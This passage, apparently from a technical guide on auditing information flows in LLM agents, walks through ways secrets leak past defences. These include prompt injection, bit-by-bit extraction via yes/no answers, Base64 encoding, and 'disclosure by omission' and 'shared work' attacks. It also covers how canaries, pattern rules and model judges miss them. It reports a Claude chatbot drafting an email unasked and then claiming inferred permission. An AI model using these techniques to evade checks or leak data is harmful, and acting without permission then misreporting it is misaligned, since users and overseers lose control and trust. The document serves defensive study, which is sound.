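The case for accepting explicit secrecy is weaker when an attacker can influence the agent's choices. Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring implicit flows is especially unsafe with malicious code, because the attacker can choose which flows to use. A prompt injection gives an attacker similar power over an agent. Ten yes-or-no actions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, enough to give each of the 999 prices in whole thousands below one million its own combination, so the agent could reveal the price without writing a digit. Before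 accepting explicit secrecy for Dana's assistant, the auditor should therefore find out whether text such as E3 can reach the model that chooses the actions.

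## Declassification: letting some information out on purpose

Suppose Priya also writes in her email, E2, that a site visit has moved to Friday at ten. Marco needs to know this, and Priya would be happy for him to know. But under the label rules, the assistant may not send him anything it writes after reading E2. To pass on the new time, it needs an exception. Declassification provides one by deliberately relaxing a label so that some protected information may leave.

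Many ordinary systems depend on such exceptions. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give the example of a password check, where even a failed attempt reveals that the guess was wrong. A payroll database that publishes the average salary releases something computed from every individual salary. Someone could exploit these exceptions to learn more than the designer intended.

An auditor should look hardest at these exceptions. The software's label check blocks forbidden flows elsewhere, but here protected data is let out by design, so a leak can leave the same record as a proper release. Garby and colleagues make this criticism of an option in FIDES that lets small values, such as a yes or no, pass the policy. They argue that each relaxation should be an explicit step in the program, so that a reviewer can find it.

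### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands classify release rules by four questions. For Dana's assistant, a complete rule might be:

- What: the time of the site visit, but not the price.
- Who: Priya decides, because the information is hers.
- Where: only one release function, which keeps a record, may send the time.
- When: only after Marco has signed a confidentiality agreement.

A rule that covers only some of these leaves gaps. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that releases at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. The policy limits what is released but not who chooses the digits, so an attacker who requests different digits each time can collect all sixteen in four purchases.

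A rule about what information may leave must also account for what the recipient can work out from it. Under one formal definition, delimited release, permission to reveal the deposit is also permission to reveal the reserve, because Marco can calculate the reserve from the deposit.

"Where" needs its own rule because a program can satisfy the same definition without using its official release step, provided it reveals only what that step would have revealed. If Dana's assistant did this, Marco would learn nothing he shouldn't, but the auditor would have no record of the release.

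### Robust declassification

In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic call declassification robust if attackers cannot affect what information the system releases or whether it releases it. An attacker who interferes then learns no more than one who only watches, so the reviewer can judge the releases as though nobody were attacking.

Their example is a program that releases a secret, *z*, if a condition, *x*, is true. Dana's version might be "if Marco has signed the agreement, send him the notes file". An outsider could affect whether the release happens by forging a message saying that Marco has signed, or affect what it contains by tricking the assistant into copying the price into the notes. The release is robust only if the outsider can do neither.

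FIDES allows an action only if trusted data determined it, a rule that Costa and colleagues describe as a form of robust declassification. The rule fits that description only if the check covers the text of the email as well as the choice of tool and recipient. If the text is exempt, an instruction in E3 can get the quarantined model to put the price in Marco's summary. A stranger would then have influenced what Marco received, even though Dana chose him as the recipient.

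Like that FIDES rule, robustness offers no protection against the assistant's own mistakes, because it treats any leak that no attacker influenced as intended.

It can also be too strict. Suppose Priya lets Marco ask whether his offer meets the reserve. His offer then affects what he learns, just as a guess affects what a password check reveals. Myers and colleagues permit such cases through endorsement, an explicit decision to treat particular untrusted data as trusted. Each endorsement gives an outsider some control over a release, so an auditor should review endorsements too.

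### Redaction and narrow releases

Redaction removes the protected part of a text and releases the rest. For Dana, software could delete "480,000" from a summary of E2 and leave the time of the visit. Redaction works well for data in a fixed format, such as card numbers, but it fails if the summary says the seller will accept 20,000 less than last year and Marco remembers last year's figure.

A safer approach is to specify what may leave instead of what must be removed. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model can propose a value, but trusted code converts it to a standard form, checks it and releases it only to a specified field. Suitable values include a time interval, a file path or a choice from a short list, while free-form explanations stay protected. The time of the site visit would fit this scheme. The scheme also permits hashes, but hashing is a poor way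 to hide a short value such as the price.

Shim and colleagues leave the decision to a separate model call, which receives only the protected records and the proposed text, so an attacker's arguments elsewhere in the conversation don't reach it. The call approves the text only if the text is unrelated to every protected record. This would let the assistant send Marco the schedule after reading E2, but if all of E2 is protected, it would also block the time of the visit.

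When no version of the information is suitable for release, the protocol in *MNC* (2026) allows the system to keep the computation private, send nothing or ask the user.

### Answers of limited size

The option in FIDES that Garby and colleagues criticise limits how much an answer can carry. The quarantined model reads the protected text and has to answer in a form that the planner specified beforehand. Costa and colleagues order these forms by capacity:

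yes or no ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

FIDES adds the form of an answer to the answer's label, so a policy can allow a yes or no drawn from a protected email but block a sentence from the same email.

Researchers measure capacity in bits. If a secret has *N* equally likely values and an answer leaves *M* of them possible, the answer has released

log₂(*N* / *M*) bits.

One bit of information halves the number of possibilities. On average, a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice from *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, while free text has no fixed limit.

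Suppose Marco knows only that the reserve is a whole number of thousands from 0 to 1,023,000, and that all 1,024 values are equally likely. Identifying the price takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The assistant may not tell him the price, but it may answer yes or no. He asks whether the reserve is at least a certain amount, and each time chooses the amount that divides the remaining prices in half:

| At least | Answer | Possible prices left | Bits released so far |
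|---|---|---|---|
| 512,000? | No | 512 | 1 |
| 256,000? | Yes | 256 | 2 |
| 384,000? | Yes | 128 | 3 |
| 448,000? | Yes | 64 | 4 |
| 480,000? | Yes | 32 | 5 |
| 496,000? | No | 16 | 6 |
| 488,000? | No | 8 | 7 |
| 484,000? | No | 4 | 8 |
| 482,000? | No | 2 | 9 |
| 481,000? | No | 1 | 10 |

Marco now knows that the reserve is 480,000. Each answer looks harmless, and each would pass a rule that allows one bit.

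The same scale applies to the paraphrased price. If Marco takes "just under half a million" to mean 475,000 to 499,000, 25 prices remain possible, and the phrase has released about 5.4 of the 10 bits.

The one-bit limit is an average, so a single answer can reveal more. If Marco asks whether the reserve is exactly 480,000, a yes gives him all ten bits. But most such guesses would be wrong, so each question releases only about 0.01 bits on average. Sabelfeld and Sands note that repeating such a test enough times can still reveal the whole secret, only more slowly. Ten exact guesses give Marco about a 1% chance of finding the reserve, while ten well-chosen thresholds are certain to find it.

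A limit on each answer is therefore not enough. FIDES's labels do not keep a count, because joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label. Garby and colleagues also point out that FIDES's evaluation never used this option, so the results provide no evidence about how safe the option is.

The system needs to keep a running total of how much it has disclosed about each secret, across all answers, sessions and recipients. If the total restarts with each conversation, Marco can ask five questions today and five more tomorrow. If each recipient has a separate total, Marco can ask five questions, then pass the answers to a colleague who asks the rest.

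Even an accurate count of the bits disclosed does not measure harm. If Marco can spend at most 500,000, he may need to ask only whether the reserve is above that. If he already knows that it is between 450,000 and 500,000, six questions will identify it. An auditor should therefore also consider what the recipient could conclude from the answers.

### How carefully people approve

The remaining mechanism is to show a person the proposed release and let them decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 production agent systems requested approval for some actions at runtime.

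Users of Claude Code accept 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This does not prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. Stronger evidence of carelessness comes from Anthropic's experiment in which paid developers let most of the dangerous commands through. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

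*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so practitioners are probably less careful than the figures suggest.

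Dana is more like the participants in Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action accepted 40.3% of those seven. Most agreed to an unrequested call to the airport, which seems harmless, but 35.3% let the agent read private messages and 20.6% let it post publicly that they were travelling. No real data was at risk, which may have made them less cautious. But the prompts described each action in plain language, including the data or recipient involved, which many real products do not.

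Writing rules in advance did not help. Another group could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The share of excessive actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on each action individually. Participants approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. They still reported feeling highly in control, so a user's confidence is poor evidence that the approvals worked.

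### What the prompts show and what products ask

Some approval prompts give users too little information to decide well. Wang and colleagues found that some products showed little more than "Allow this action?", while others showed the raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

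Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026:

| Agent | What it asked |
|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Asked by default, but under "Needs approval" a model sometimes approved actions without telling the user |
| Claude Cowork | Asked for access to folders, which the user could not later withdraw within the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked about every action that had a permission setting |
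| ChatGPT, agent mode | Offered no permission settings for its remote browser, which could open Gmail |
| Codex | Asked by default, with an optional model reviewer |

In one test, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking and, when questioned, claimed it had inferred permission from the request.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode, its automated reviewer, would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In Anthropic's experiment, this reviewer caught 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The human testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total to 943. But the test commands were obviously dangerous, and a reviewer that recognises those may not detect that Marco should not have the price.

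An auditor therefore cannot assume that "approved" in a log means a person made the decision. The approval may have come from a model or from a rule the user set months earlier.

### The argument over approval

The main argument for asking people is that only they know what they intended. Wang and colleagues argue that the request lacks some of the information needed for a decision, and that no model, however capable, can supply it. Suppose Dana and Priya agreed by phone this morning to tell Marco the price. The assistant could not know this without asking. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* similarly says that label checks can replace human approval for security purposes, but not for every purpose.

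The argument against user approval is that it can shift blame to the user without adding scrutiny. If Dana clicks "Allow" on her fiftieth prompt of the day, the log shows that she authorised the disclosure, even if she never saw the price. The company that built the assistant can then cite her approval, even though its design made a careful decision unlikely.

The evidence favours asking users for approval rarely and showing them more information each time. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than caution, but they show that people do not approve everything automatically. For Dana, a useful prompt would appear only when the label check fails, show the sentence containing the price, and state that it came from an email Marco was not meant to read.

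A recorded click is evidence that Dana approved something. For an auditor to establish what she approved, the log must also contain the text on her screen and show that the assistant sent exactly that text. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a release that works only once and is tied to a particular agent, destination, message and version of the source data. If the assistant added the price after Dana approved a draft, the release would no longer match the message. The system cannot control what Marco does with the email after delivery.

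## Inspecting what is sent: patterns, planted markers and model judges

A label check blocks every summary the assistant writes for Marco after reading E2, even one that leaves out the price. Software that inspects the outgoing text could let harmless summaries through and show Dana the suspicious sentence in any summary it blocks. To do either, it has to recognise the price however the assistant has written it.

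### Patterns

Companies inspected outgoing text long before they had AI agents, and called this data loss prevention. Following NIST, Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* defines it as detecting and preventing the unauthorised use and transmission of sensitive data. *Data Loss Prevention* (Liu and Kuhn, 2010) advised organisations to find out what sensitive data they held, what controls applied to it and how to keep it from leaking.

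Much of this software relies on patterns. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* describes rules that combine a primary element, such as a number in a certain format, with supporting evidence nearby, such as a keyword. Under the rule for US bank routing numbers in Microsoft's *Sensitive information types in Exchange Server*, the software reports a match with 75% confidence if it finds nine digits in the right format and a relevant keyword within 300 characters. More supporting evidence means fewer false alarms, according to Microsoft's *Compare built-in versus custom sensitive information types*, but a rule that requires a keyword will miss a routing number that appears without one.

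Dana's company could write a rule that flags any six-digit number within 300 characters of the word "reserve". It would give these results:

| Text in the email to Marco | Result |
|---|---|
| "The reserve is 480,000." | Flagged |
| "The reserve is just under half a million." | Missed |
| "The reserve is 480k." | Missed |
| "The reserve is NDgwLDAwMA==" (the price in Base64, a common encoding) | Missed |
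| "Please reserve a room. The survey cost 120,000." | Flagged by mistake |

The company could add rules for "480k" and for Base64, but it cannot list every way to describe a price. If the rule searched only for 480,000, it would no longer flag the survey, but it would still miss the other three versions. Patterns work better for data such as card numbers, which have a fixed format and a check digit.

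The rule also ignores who the recipient is. It would flag the quoted price in an email to Priya, who wrote the figure, unless the company combined the rule with a list of allowed readers.

### Canaries

A canary is a unique marker planted in data so that its appearance elsewhere proves the data travelled. Suppose Priya's mail system adds the meaningless reference "HX-7Q4-2291" to E2. If the reference turns up in Marco's inbox, the auditor knows that text from E2 reached him, without having to judge how similar the wording is. But this check misses the disclosure if the assistant copies only the price, because the reference is not copied with it.

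In a test mailbox, the auditor can make the price a canary by changing it to an unusual figure such as 483,271. Searching for that figure would catch the price if it were sent verbatim, with almost no risk of a false alarm. The search would miss a paraphrase such as "just under half a million", so the price could have leaked even if the search finds nothing.

Canaries are especially suited to passwords and access keys, which are useless to a thief unless copied exactly. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, planted fake credentials in the text the model could read. The real ones stayed in a separate store that only the tools used. If the text contains *m* real credentials and *k* fakes, and an attacker who cannot tell them apart steals one at random, then

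P(detection) = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − β),

where β is the chance of missing a fake that has leaked. With one real credential, three fakes and β = 1%, the chance of detection is about 74%. It can fall to zero if something in the text shows which credential works.

In tests, the detector caught 99% of leaks of a single planted credential. On a mixture of public attack prompts, it caught only 30% of the attacks, with no false alarms. Most of the attacks it missed probably either encoded the planted credential or did not involve one. Adding a filter on incoming text raised detection to 82%, but the combination flagged 15% of harmless prompts.

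Slow leaks are harder still to detect. In 50 invented conversations where an attacker extracted a secret a little at a time, canaries detected 6% of the attempts, while a monitor that added up the estimated information released in each turn detected 90%. A limit on yes-or-no answers needs this kind of running total. Because the estimate can be too low, Chauhan and Revankar do not present it as a guaranteed limit. The monitor also resets its total with each new conversation.

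Their prototype does not inspect the values in tool calls, such as the body of Dana's email. They call this a severe blind spot. An auditor who relies on canaries therefore has to search every tool call as well as the assistant's replies.

A company can also hide canaries in whole documents. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) proposes placing realistic decoy files with hidden identifiers among a company's shared files. If a thief gives a stolen file to an outside AI service, the service can extract the identifier and check it against a list. A company-controlled relay, or proxy, can do the same for files that staff upload. Such a check could reveal that Dana's assistant had uploaded a marked file, but a summary in the model's own words would probably not contain the identifier.

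### Model judges

A model judge is a language model used to check whether a text discloses something it should not. If the judge is given the reserve price, it can identify "just under half a million" as a description of it. It can also wrongly flag an innocent remark, such as one that half a million people live near the harbour.

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, compared the three methods on 1,000 pieces of text from agents' runs:

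| Method | Leaks found | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Canaries and patterns | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| Model judge | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All three | 93.4% | 4.8% |

Of the leaks detected in the main experiment, 82% were paraphrases or similar disclosures that neither canaries nor patterns caught. Canaries scored low partly because only some of the secrets in the test carried one. The false-alarm rates are slightly inconsistent. Adding detectors should not reduce false alarms if any one of them can raise the alarm, and elsewhere the paper gives 4.8% as the rate for the judge alone.

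The judge compares a similarity score with an adjustable threshold, which El Yagoubi and colleagues set at 0.72. On a separate set of 200 texts, the judge missed 2.8% of leaks and flagged 12.4% of harmless texts at a stricter threshold of 0.60. At 0.85, it missed 21.3% of leaks and flagged 1.2% of harmless texts.

About half of the texts in the comparison contained leaks. False alarms matter more in ordinary use, where leaks are likely to be rarer. If 1% of 10,000 emails contained leaks, then at the rates in the table the judge would catch about 93 of the 100 leaks and flag about 614 of the 9,900 harmless emails. About 13% of its alarms would be real. An auditor could work through 707 flagged emails after an incident, but a user who saw that many prompts would probably start approving them without reading them.

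NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, also matches texts by meaning, but it does so after the run.

#### PrivacyChecker

Wang and colleagues used a method called PrivacyChecker to make models list and judge each flow before writing. It can go in the agent's general instructions, in the description of the mail tool, or in a separate tool that the agent must call before sending anything. The separate tool reads the draft and the record of the agent's actions, and returns a verdict.

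The tests ran each version of PrivacyChecker with OpenAI's o3 model and working Gmail and Notion tools. Without PrivacyChecker, the agent leaked in 26.3% of cases. The rate fell to 8.7% when the check was in the mail tool, 8.0% when it was in the general instructions and 5.3% when it was a separate tool. There were only about 150 cases, so the best and worst of these positions differ by about five leaks. When a second agent made the request, the separate tool did worst of the three.

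PrivacyChecker was less effective on more complex tasks. The leak rate was 6.7% when tasks required two tools and 16.7% when they required three, although only 36 tasks required three. The model often failed to identify a flow. In a separate test, GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 8.3% to 4.3% when the researchers gave it a correct list of flows. The judge may therefore fail to detect the price in the draft, even if it can correctly classify sharing the price with Marco as a violation.

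#### Anthropic's reviewer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also removes tool results, because they can contain injected instructions.

A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower stage, which reasons about them. Adding the slower stage raised the share of missed attempts from 1.8% to 5.7% in tests on 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, but it cut the share of real tool calls blocked by mistake from 8.5% to 0.4%.

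The full system also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

Anthropic strengthened the reviewer after the safety company Apollo Research attacked it. The reviewer's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It now has rules about where confidential information may go, and checks whether shared code is going to a public or private destination.

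With the tool results removed, the reviewer would receive Dana's request for a summary and an email to Marco containing a price, but not E2. It therefore could not determine that the price came from a message meant only for her and Priya. Anthropic acknowledges that the reviewer loses information about where values came from, and accepts this to make it more resistant to injection.

### How a conversation can mislead the judge

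Shim and colleagues studied what happens when the agent's own model judges each disclosure and the person who wants the information can write in the conversation. They used SPR, a simulation in which one agent holds someone's private information and another tries to get it.

SPR's developers used an automated search to find instructions that helped an agent resist such requests. One of the strongest sets told the agent to check who was asking, request consent from the person concerned and wait for a direct reply. An agent with these instructions leaked between 1.9% and 3.0% of the protected items when faced with attacks the same search had produced, such as forged consent.

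Shim and colleagues then tried three strategies that used only ordinary requests, with no prompt injection:

- **Shared work.** The attacker presents the disclosure as a contribution to a joint project. The agent leaked 52.2% of the items.
- **Disclosure by omission.** The attacker asks the agent to correct a list that mixes true and false entries. The agent deletes the false ones, and by leaving the others it confirms that they are true. It leaked 75.6% of the items.
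- **Separate channels.** The attacker makes the request in one place and has the agent put the information in another. The agent leaked 43.8% of the items.

The instructions failed because they took effect only once the model identified a request for information, so a model that treated the task as tidying a list never started the check. More detailed instructions did not help. The agent leaked between 13.3% and 54.7% of the items under the same three strategies when a simpler set told it to verify consent.

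Marco could learn the reserve price from Dana's assistant through disclosure by omission. He could share a list of ten possible prices and ask the assistant to remove the wrong ones. If it deletes nine and writes nothing, the remaining figure is the reserve price. A pattern scan of the assistant's own words would find no price, because Marco typed every figure. This works only if the right figure is among his guesses.

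### How FlowSeal checks a message

The defence that Shim and colleagues built, FlowSeal, moves the decision to run a check out of the model. For Dana's email to Marco, it would work like this:

1. Before the run, the company registers the protected records. Each entry gives the owner, the text and the people who may receive it. Software can take the owner from provenance, such as the sender of an email.
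2. When the assistant reads something, FlowSeal scans the result for registered records and notes which ones it contains. Anything the assistant makes from several records gets the join of their labels.
3. When the assistant tries to write or share anything, ordinary code called an interceptor stops the call and finds the recipient. It lets the call through for a trusted recipient and refuses it for a banned one. Marco is neither.
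4. If Marco may not receive some of the protected records, the interceptor passes those records and the proposed email to the isolated model call that decides on releases. This content checker answers "safe" or "blocked" without giving a reason.
5. If the answer is "blocked", the assistant can rewrite the email or request the owner's permission.

The email quoting the price should fail at step 4, and so should the paraphrase, because the checker can compare "just under half a million" with the figure in E2. A summary of the schedule should pass. The checker might also catch disclosure by omission, since it can match the only price left on Marco's list to the protected one. It would probably approve the meeting proposal, which contains nothing that resembles E2.

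The assistant also receives instructions and four tools for listing the protected records, identifying their owners, requesting permission and testing a draft. It can ignore the instructions and tools, but it cannot avoid the interceptor.

### What the tests found

The table gives the share of protected items leaked in the simulation. Each attack ran three times on each of 105 scenarios.

| Attack | Consent instructions | FlowSeal |
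|---|---|---|
| Forged consent | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Excuses for skipping consent | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Shared work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Disclosure by omission | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the items across all eight kinds of attack, including some adapted from other benchmarks. In the shared-work attack, the rate stayed below 2% with each of the three models used to run the agent.

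With FlowSeal, agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the five other defences and 44.7% for the consent instructions in the table. None of these tasks required protected information. In a separate test, where the information's owner would agree to share it if asked, agents with FlowSeal shared only 32.7% of what they should have, while those with four of the other defences shared between 61.0% and 85.6%. Agents with FlowSeal also asked for permission less often, so even if Priya were happy for Marco to know the price, Dana's assistant might never ask her.

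FlowSeal cost about 18% more per run than an agent with no defence and took 37% longer, partly because agents kept rewriting blocked messages.

Shim and colleagues also compared FlowSeal with PrivacyChecker on real Gmail and Notion accounts, using disclosure by omission. The agent leaked 34.7% of the items with PrivacyChecker and none with FlowSeal. PrivacyChecker read the attacker's page, which described the disclosure as a legitimate exchange of medical information, and approved the disclosure on that basis. Its verdict was also only advice, so the agent could have ignored a refusal. The test was small, and it counted only facts copied word for word, so it could not show whether either system let paraphrases through.

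The simulation compared FlowSeal with five other defences, all of which relied on a model's judgement. It did not include FIDES or any other system that checks labels in software, so it does not show whether FlowSeal is safer than those systems or allows more useful work.

### What still rests on a model's judgement

Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the content checker wrongly approves it. They do not prove that the checker is accurate.

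In tests of the shared-work attack, removing FlowSeal's interceptor raised leakage from 0.5% to 28.4%. Leakage rose to 24.9% when the checker approved everything. When the checker refused everything, leakage was 1.3%, but the agent completed no tasks. FlowSeal therefore depends on a model to tell harmless messages from harmful ones.

Leakage rose to 8.8% when the researchers removed the voluntary instructions, even though they describe this layer as not critical to security. Without this guidance, agents may have sent the checker more borderline drafts, giving it more chances to make a mistake.

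The checker's main weakness is that it misses some paraphrases, though it recognises many more than a pattern could. It can also block a harmless message that mentions a protected record. Shim and colleagues warn that someone could split a fact across several messages that each look harmless. In one of their recorded runs, the agent tested a vaguer draft and the checker rated it safe, but the interceptor's own check blocked the draft when the agent tried to post it.

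Registration is another weak point. In one failed run, the agent disclosed a health detail that nobody had registered, so the checker had nothing to compare it with. If Dana's company registers only attachments, the price in the body of E2 is unprotected.

The study also leaves out traffic analysis and prompt injection, and assumes that the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy. Shim and colleagues argue that newer models and separate filters can deal with injection. If an injection led the agent to email the outside address in E3, the interceptor would still check the email, but they did not test such a case. The low leak rates are therefore evidence about requests like Marco's for the price, not about hidden instructions from a stranger.

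PrivacyChecker, Anthropic's reviewer and FlowSeal's checker each lack something that would help them judge Dana's email:

| Judge | What it reads | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | The draft and the agent's earlier steps | Protection from misleading text in those steps |
| Anthropic's reviewer | The user's messages and the tool calls | E2, and so the origin of the price |
| FlowSeal's checker | The protected records and the draft | Dana's request, and so what she meant to share |

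An auditor of FlowSeal should start with the list of trusted recipients. In the published procedure, the interceptor lets through any message to a trusted recipient before it checks individual records. When an owner approves one disclosure, the recipient becomes trusted only for the approved records. The auditor has to confirm that the software applies this limit, because otherwise Priya's permission to tell Marco the time of the site visit could also release the price.

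The checker's one-word answers reveal little to an attacker, but they also give the auditor no explanation. The log should therefore keep the records and the draft that the checker compared, and the model version. The auditor can then repeat the comparison several times to see whether the answer changes.

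## Reconstructing flows after a run has finished

Priya has found out that Marco knows the reserve price, and the auditor has the log of Dana's run. An offline audit works from such a log after the run is over. It comes too late to stop the email, but the auditor can take as long as necessary, and a false alarm does not interrupt Dana's work. We assume that the log is complete and unaltered.

The auditor has to find which source reached which sink, and how. The provenance graph connects all three emails to the message Marco received, so the auditor must still work out which of them the assistant used.

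### How NeuroTaint traces a flow

NeuroTaint, which *Ghost in the Agent* introduced in April 2026, automates this search. It needs the prompts, the model's written reasoning, every tool call with its result, and a file listing which tools count as sources and sinks. It treats each tool result as one source, so suppose that Dana's mail tool logs E1, E2 and E3 separately. For the email to Marco, NeuroTaint would go through these steps:

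1. Provenance graph: it finds every source whose text could have reached the email. Here, these are E1, E2 and E3.
2. Canary match: it looks in the email for a random marker that it added to each source during the run.
3. Shared text: it finds the longest sequence that appears in the same order in the source and the email, allowing gaps. It divides the length of this sequence by the length of the shorter text, and a score of 0.15 or more counts as a flow.
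4. Similarity of meaning: a small model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. NeuroTaint compares the lists and usually requires a score of at least 0.60.
5. Comparison by fragments: it splits a long source into groups of sentences and compares each group with the email. One sentence about the price has little effect on the score for a long message, but a large effect on the score for its own fragment.
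6. Counterfactual question: if the text comparisons find nothing, it considers whether the assistant would have sent the same email without the source.

The canary match works only if NeuroTaint was already running when the assistant read the mail. An auditor who arrives a week later has to start with the shared text.

Suppose E2 contains "The seller's reserve price is 480,000" and the email contains "Priya says the reserve is 480,000". Counted by word, the sentences share four of six in the same order, a score of 0.67. "They will accept just under half a million" shares none, so detecting that paraphrase depends on the comparisons of meaning. The threshold for shared text is low because the text an agent sends is often short. In a 20-word email, three matching words would meet it, and they could be common words such as "the".

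### Asking what would have happened otherwise

To answer the counterfactual question, NeuroTaint copies the context and replaces E2 with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found". It then prompts a language model with both versions to judge whether the agent would still have made the same tool call with the neutral text. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow.

The model also rates its own confidence between 0 and 1, and NeuroTaint uses that rating as the score for the flow. *Ghost in the Agent* warns that the rating is not a calibrated probability, so answers rated 0.9 are not necessarily right nine times in ten. NeuroTaint has the model predict what the assistant would have done instead of rerunning the assistant, though only reruns could show how often it proposes a meeting at each price.

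Replacing E2 removes everything in it, not just the price. If the assistant proposed a meeting because E2 mentioned the site visit, the model's answer should be that the proposal depended on E2, even though the price had no effect on it. Changing only the price would test the auditor's suspicion more directly.

A permitted flow can also hide a forbidden one. Suppose the email repeats the time of the site visit, which Priya is happy for Marco to know. The text comparison finds a flow from E2, so NeuroTaint does not go on to check why the assistant proposed a meeting.

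NeuroTaint removes one source at a time. If E1 and E2 each gave the assistant enough reason to propose the meeting, it would still have proposed it with only one of them, so NeuroTaint would report neither. NeuroTaint does report both emails if the assistant needed both, because removing either one would prevent the proposal.

### Results on TaintBench

NeuroTaint's developers tested it on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they built in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, text from a source is meant to reach a sink or influence its use. In the other half, the agent uses both a source and a sink, but no such flow should occur. The developers ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, and counted a flow as detected if at least three runs raised an alarm.

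NeuroTaint was compared with FIDES, the label-checking system, which was used here as a detector. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of flows that the detector finds.

| Detector | Flows found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.935 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.505 | 0.540 |

Recall depended on the evidence that a flow left:

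| Evidence needed | Scenarios | NeuroTaint's recall | FIDES's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 15 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Shared text | 45 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 0.882 | 0.471 |
| Fragments | 15 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Counterfactual answer | 40 | 0.925 | 0.425 |

NeuroTaint missed 13 flows. It should have recognised ten of them by their meaning, but in seven of those ten the agent had reworded the text several times, until too little of the original meaning remained to pass the threshold. The remaining three of the 13 affected only the agent's choice of action.

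Fourteen of NeuroTaint's 16 false alarms came from scenarios in which the agent's output covered the same topic as a source without drawing on it. TaintBench has only 14 such scenarios, so NeuroTaint got all of them wrong. The other two false alarms came from the remaining 186 scenarios without a flow.

This is a serious weakness for Dana's mailbox, because all three emails are about the Harbour contract. A correct summary of E1 would cover the same topic as E2, so NeuroTaint might well list E2 as a source. The auditor should check whether the email contains something found only in E2, such as the price.

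When stronger models served as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.521 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.547 for Claude Opus 4.6, while precision stayed close to 0.89. Much of this drop probably occurred because the agents behaved better. TaintBench labels each scenario rather than each run, so if a stronger model ignores an injected instruction and no flow occurs, NeuroTaint is still marked as having missed one. The results therefore do not show how well NeuroTaint would detect a leak by a newer agent.

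### How fair the comparison is

NeuroTaint's large advantage appears only on TaintBench, which its developers built and which covers the kinds of flow they designed NeuroTaint to find. On two older benchmarks, the systems were almost equal, with combined precision and recall scores of 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent and 0.760 for both on part of ToolEmu. Those benchmarks are a poor test of tracing, though, because they label unsafe actions instead of flows.

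FIDES also has a different purpose, which is to block flows that might occur. It is meant to stop a summary written after reading E2 even if the summary omits the price, but TaintBench would count stopping it as a false alarm.

Under FIDES's published rule, anything the model writes after reading a source carries that source's label, so FIDES should flag almost every flow within a single session. But excluding the 30 scenarios that crossed between sessions or agents, it found only 103 of the remaining 170. It raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks. The version tested probably used a narrower rule or failed to recognise some tools, so the result is weak evidence of how many leaks FIDES would prevent.

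NeuroTaint's own false-alarm rate may be understated. The developers used a similarity threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.60 for what they call "safe-control policies". The name suggests that these policies applied to scenarios without a flow. If so, the higher threshold made NeuroTaint less likely to raise an alarm in the scenarios where any alarm would have been false. An auditor cannot adjust the threshold this way, because nobody knows in advance which runs are harmless.

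The majority vote over five runs also differs from practice. Dana's assistant ran once, and the error rates for a single run could be higher.

### How many alarms would be real

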